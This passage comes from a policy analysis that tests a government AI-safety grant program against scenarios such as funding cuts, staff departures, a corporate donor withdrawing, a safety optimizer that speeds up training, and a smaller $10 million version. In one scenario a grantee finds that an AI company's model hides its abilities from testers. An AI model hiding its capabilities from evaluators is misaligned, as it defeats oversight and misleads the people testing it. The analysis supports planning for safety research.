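and the government saves $40.5 million. That is still a large saving, so the guarantee softens a determined attack but doesn't prevent one. The $20 million in the reserve could pay 53 of the teams for one more year after that. New work would stop, and the partners would have to decide whether to continue without NSF.

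The manager would probably see signs of trouble before any cancellation. The director might leave a senior post empty or let recommended awards pile up unsigned. Atkinson appointed a task force to review RANN well before NSF closed it. An outside evaluation in year three, arranged before the new director arrived, would let the program's supporters compare its findings with those of an internal review.

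### Most of the core team leaves together

In year four, eight of the 12 senior researchers resign to start a nonprofit. Each had been supervising 12 grants, so the four who stay would have 36 each.

Higher pay might not have kept them. An extra $100,000 for each of the 12 would cost $1.2 million a year, about half the cost of one new grant, so it is worth trying. But in *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving gave family reasons for leaving the AI Security Institute. Irving called the institute a favorite job and planned to keep advising it, so a manager watching for unhappy staff would have missed this departure. The close work between the institute's alignment team and Timaeus was a better warning, since Resolution gives that experience as one of the main reasons the two groups joined forces.

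The program can limit the damage by assigning two senior researchers to every grant. If the eight who leave are a random selection, the chance that a grant loses both is

(8/12) × (7/11) = 42 percent,

so about 83 of the 144 grants keep someone who knows them. With a single supervisor, only 48 would. The two should come from different research areas, since close colleagues are the most likely to leave together.

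Payments and computing contracts continue because other staff manage them, but the next call for proposals has to wait. If the program can hire six senior researchers a year, it needs 16 months to replace eight. The vacancies free up $3.2 million a year in salaries, which can pay visiting academics to do the 36 halfway reviews due that year. Former staff know the field well and should be able to apply for later grants, but the program should keep them away from any proposal that competes with one they handled.

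### The largest partner withdraws

After a grant recipient publishes evidence that one of the AI company's models hides its abilities from testers, the company stops giving its $10 million a year. The program now has $90 million and can make (90 − 18) / 2.28, or 31, new grants instead of 36. If the company had supplied 21 percent of the budget, as OpenAI did for the Alignment Project, the program would have made ten fewer new grants. Grants already awarded continue.

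Losing access to the company's models could do more harm than losing its money. If half of each year's 12 testing grants depend on the company's unreleased models, then by year four a loss of access would leave 24 active projects without the models they study. The access agreement should therefore be separate from the donation, require a year's notice before access ends, and let teams keep using the versions they have until their grants end. If the company refuses these terms, the program should award fewer grants that need its models, even if the company donates generously.

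Partners should pay a year in advance, so that a late payment is a warning. The manager should also take notice if a partner asks to see the next list of topics early or asks about a particular team's unpublished results.

### A safety method speeds up training

One theory grant funds work on a predictable optimizer like the Stanford team's. Two years in, the grantees find that their optimizer also cuts the cost of training by 20 percent. A developer that spends $500 million a year on training would save $100 million, which equals the program's annual budget. Developers will pay to improve the optimizer themselves, so the program should stop funding that work.

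The halfway review is the clause that matters most because it lets the program recover unspent money. By then, the program has spent $1 million of the $2 million for the grant and its computing. If the experiments on steering a model's aims need only $0.4 million more, the team keeps that amount and returns the other $0.6 million. If this happened with 15 of the 180 grants, the program would recover $9 million, enough for four new grants.

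Recovering the money does not undo the speedup, which helps every developer, including careless ones. Resolution plans to publish openly unless a review finds that a result is too useful for harmful purposes. The program could do the same, with a panel that has 30 days to decide. The panel might ask the team to publish the steering results first and leave out the settings that produce the fastest training. A general power to block papers would be worse, since the next director could misuse it. Other groups will probably find the same speedup, so a delay gains months at most.

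One early sign is a progress report that includes good figures for speed but no figures for steering. The team might also ask for more computing power than it planned to use, or its students might begin leaving for training teams at companies. The decision whether to fund the optimizer deserves the most care because it comes before any harm.

### With $10 million a year

A government with a tenth of the money can't run the same program at a tenth of the size. The large program's staff alone would cost more than the entire smaller budget.

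| Item | $ million a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 7.0 | 10 new grants of $0.7 million, each lasting three years |
| Computing | 1.0 | $0.1 million for each new grant |
| Staff | 1.2 | Two program managers, two grant officers and travel |
| Review | 0.3 | Outside reviewers and halfway checks |
| Reserve | 0.5 | Finishing grants already awarded |
| Total | 10.0 | |

The program should fund one research area, the theory of how training shapes a model's aims, with small experiments on open models. At the October AWS rate of $5.97 per chip-hour, $100,000 would run two H100 chips for almost a year, enough for many such experiments. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving admits he once believed that most useful safety work belonged inside AI companies, but now thinks outsiders can do far more of it. A small program should leave the exceptions to others. According to Irving, these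 are mainly experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to a frontier model's inner workings.

It should also leave out an in-house research team, a shared cluster, investment in companies and large corporate donors. A $2 million gift from one AI company would be a sixth of the enlarged budget, and two program managers would find it hard to refuse that company a favor. The program should be part of an existing science agency, because a new agency or a special law would take years to win and would protect very little money. It should keep the same rule of committing each grant's full cost at the start.

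Small programs are more vulnerable to losing money or staff. A 40 percent cut leaves $6 million, which covers $1.5 million for staff and review and only five new grants of $0.85 million each, including computing and reserve. If one manager leaves, the program loses half its expertise, so a researcher at another agency should know the grants well enough to step in.

Joining a shared fund would avoid most of these problems. Ten million dollars is about £7.5 million, more than OpenAI gave the Alignment Project, and a government that offered it every year could reasonably ask for a say in choosing topics. But the AI Security Institute has no similar round open to join, and a government that waits for one may spend nothing. The government could instead run its own call in the first year, using the Alignment Project's published criteria so that the two programs could merge later, and invite the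 41 shortlisted teams that the Alignment Project turned down to apply first.
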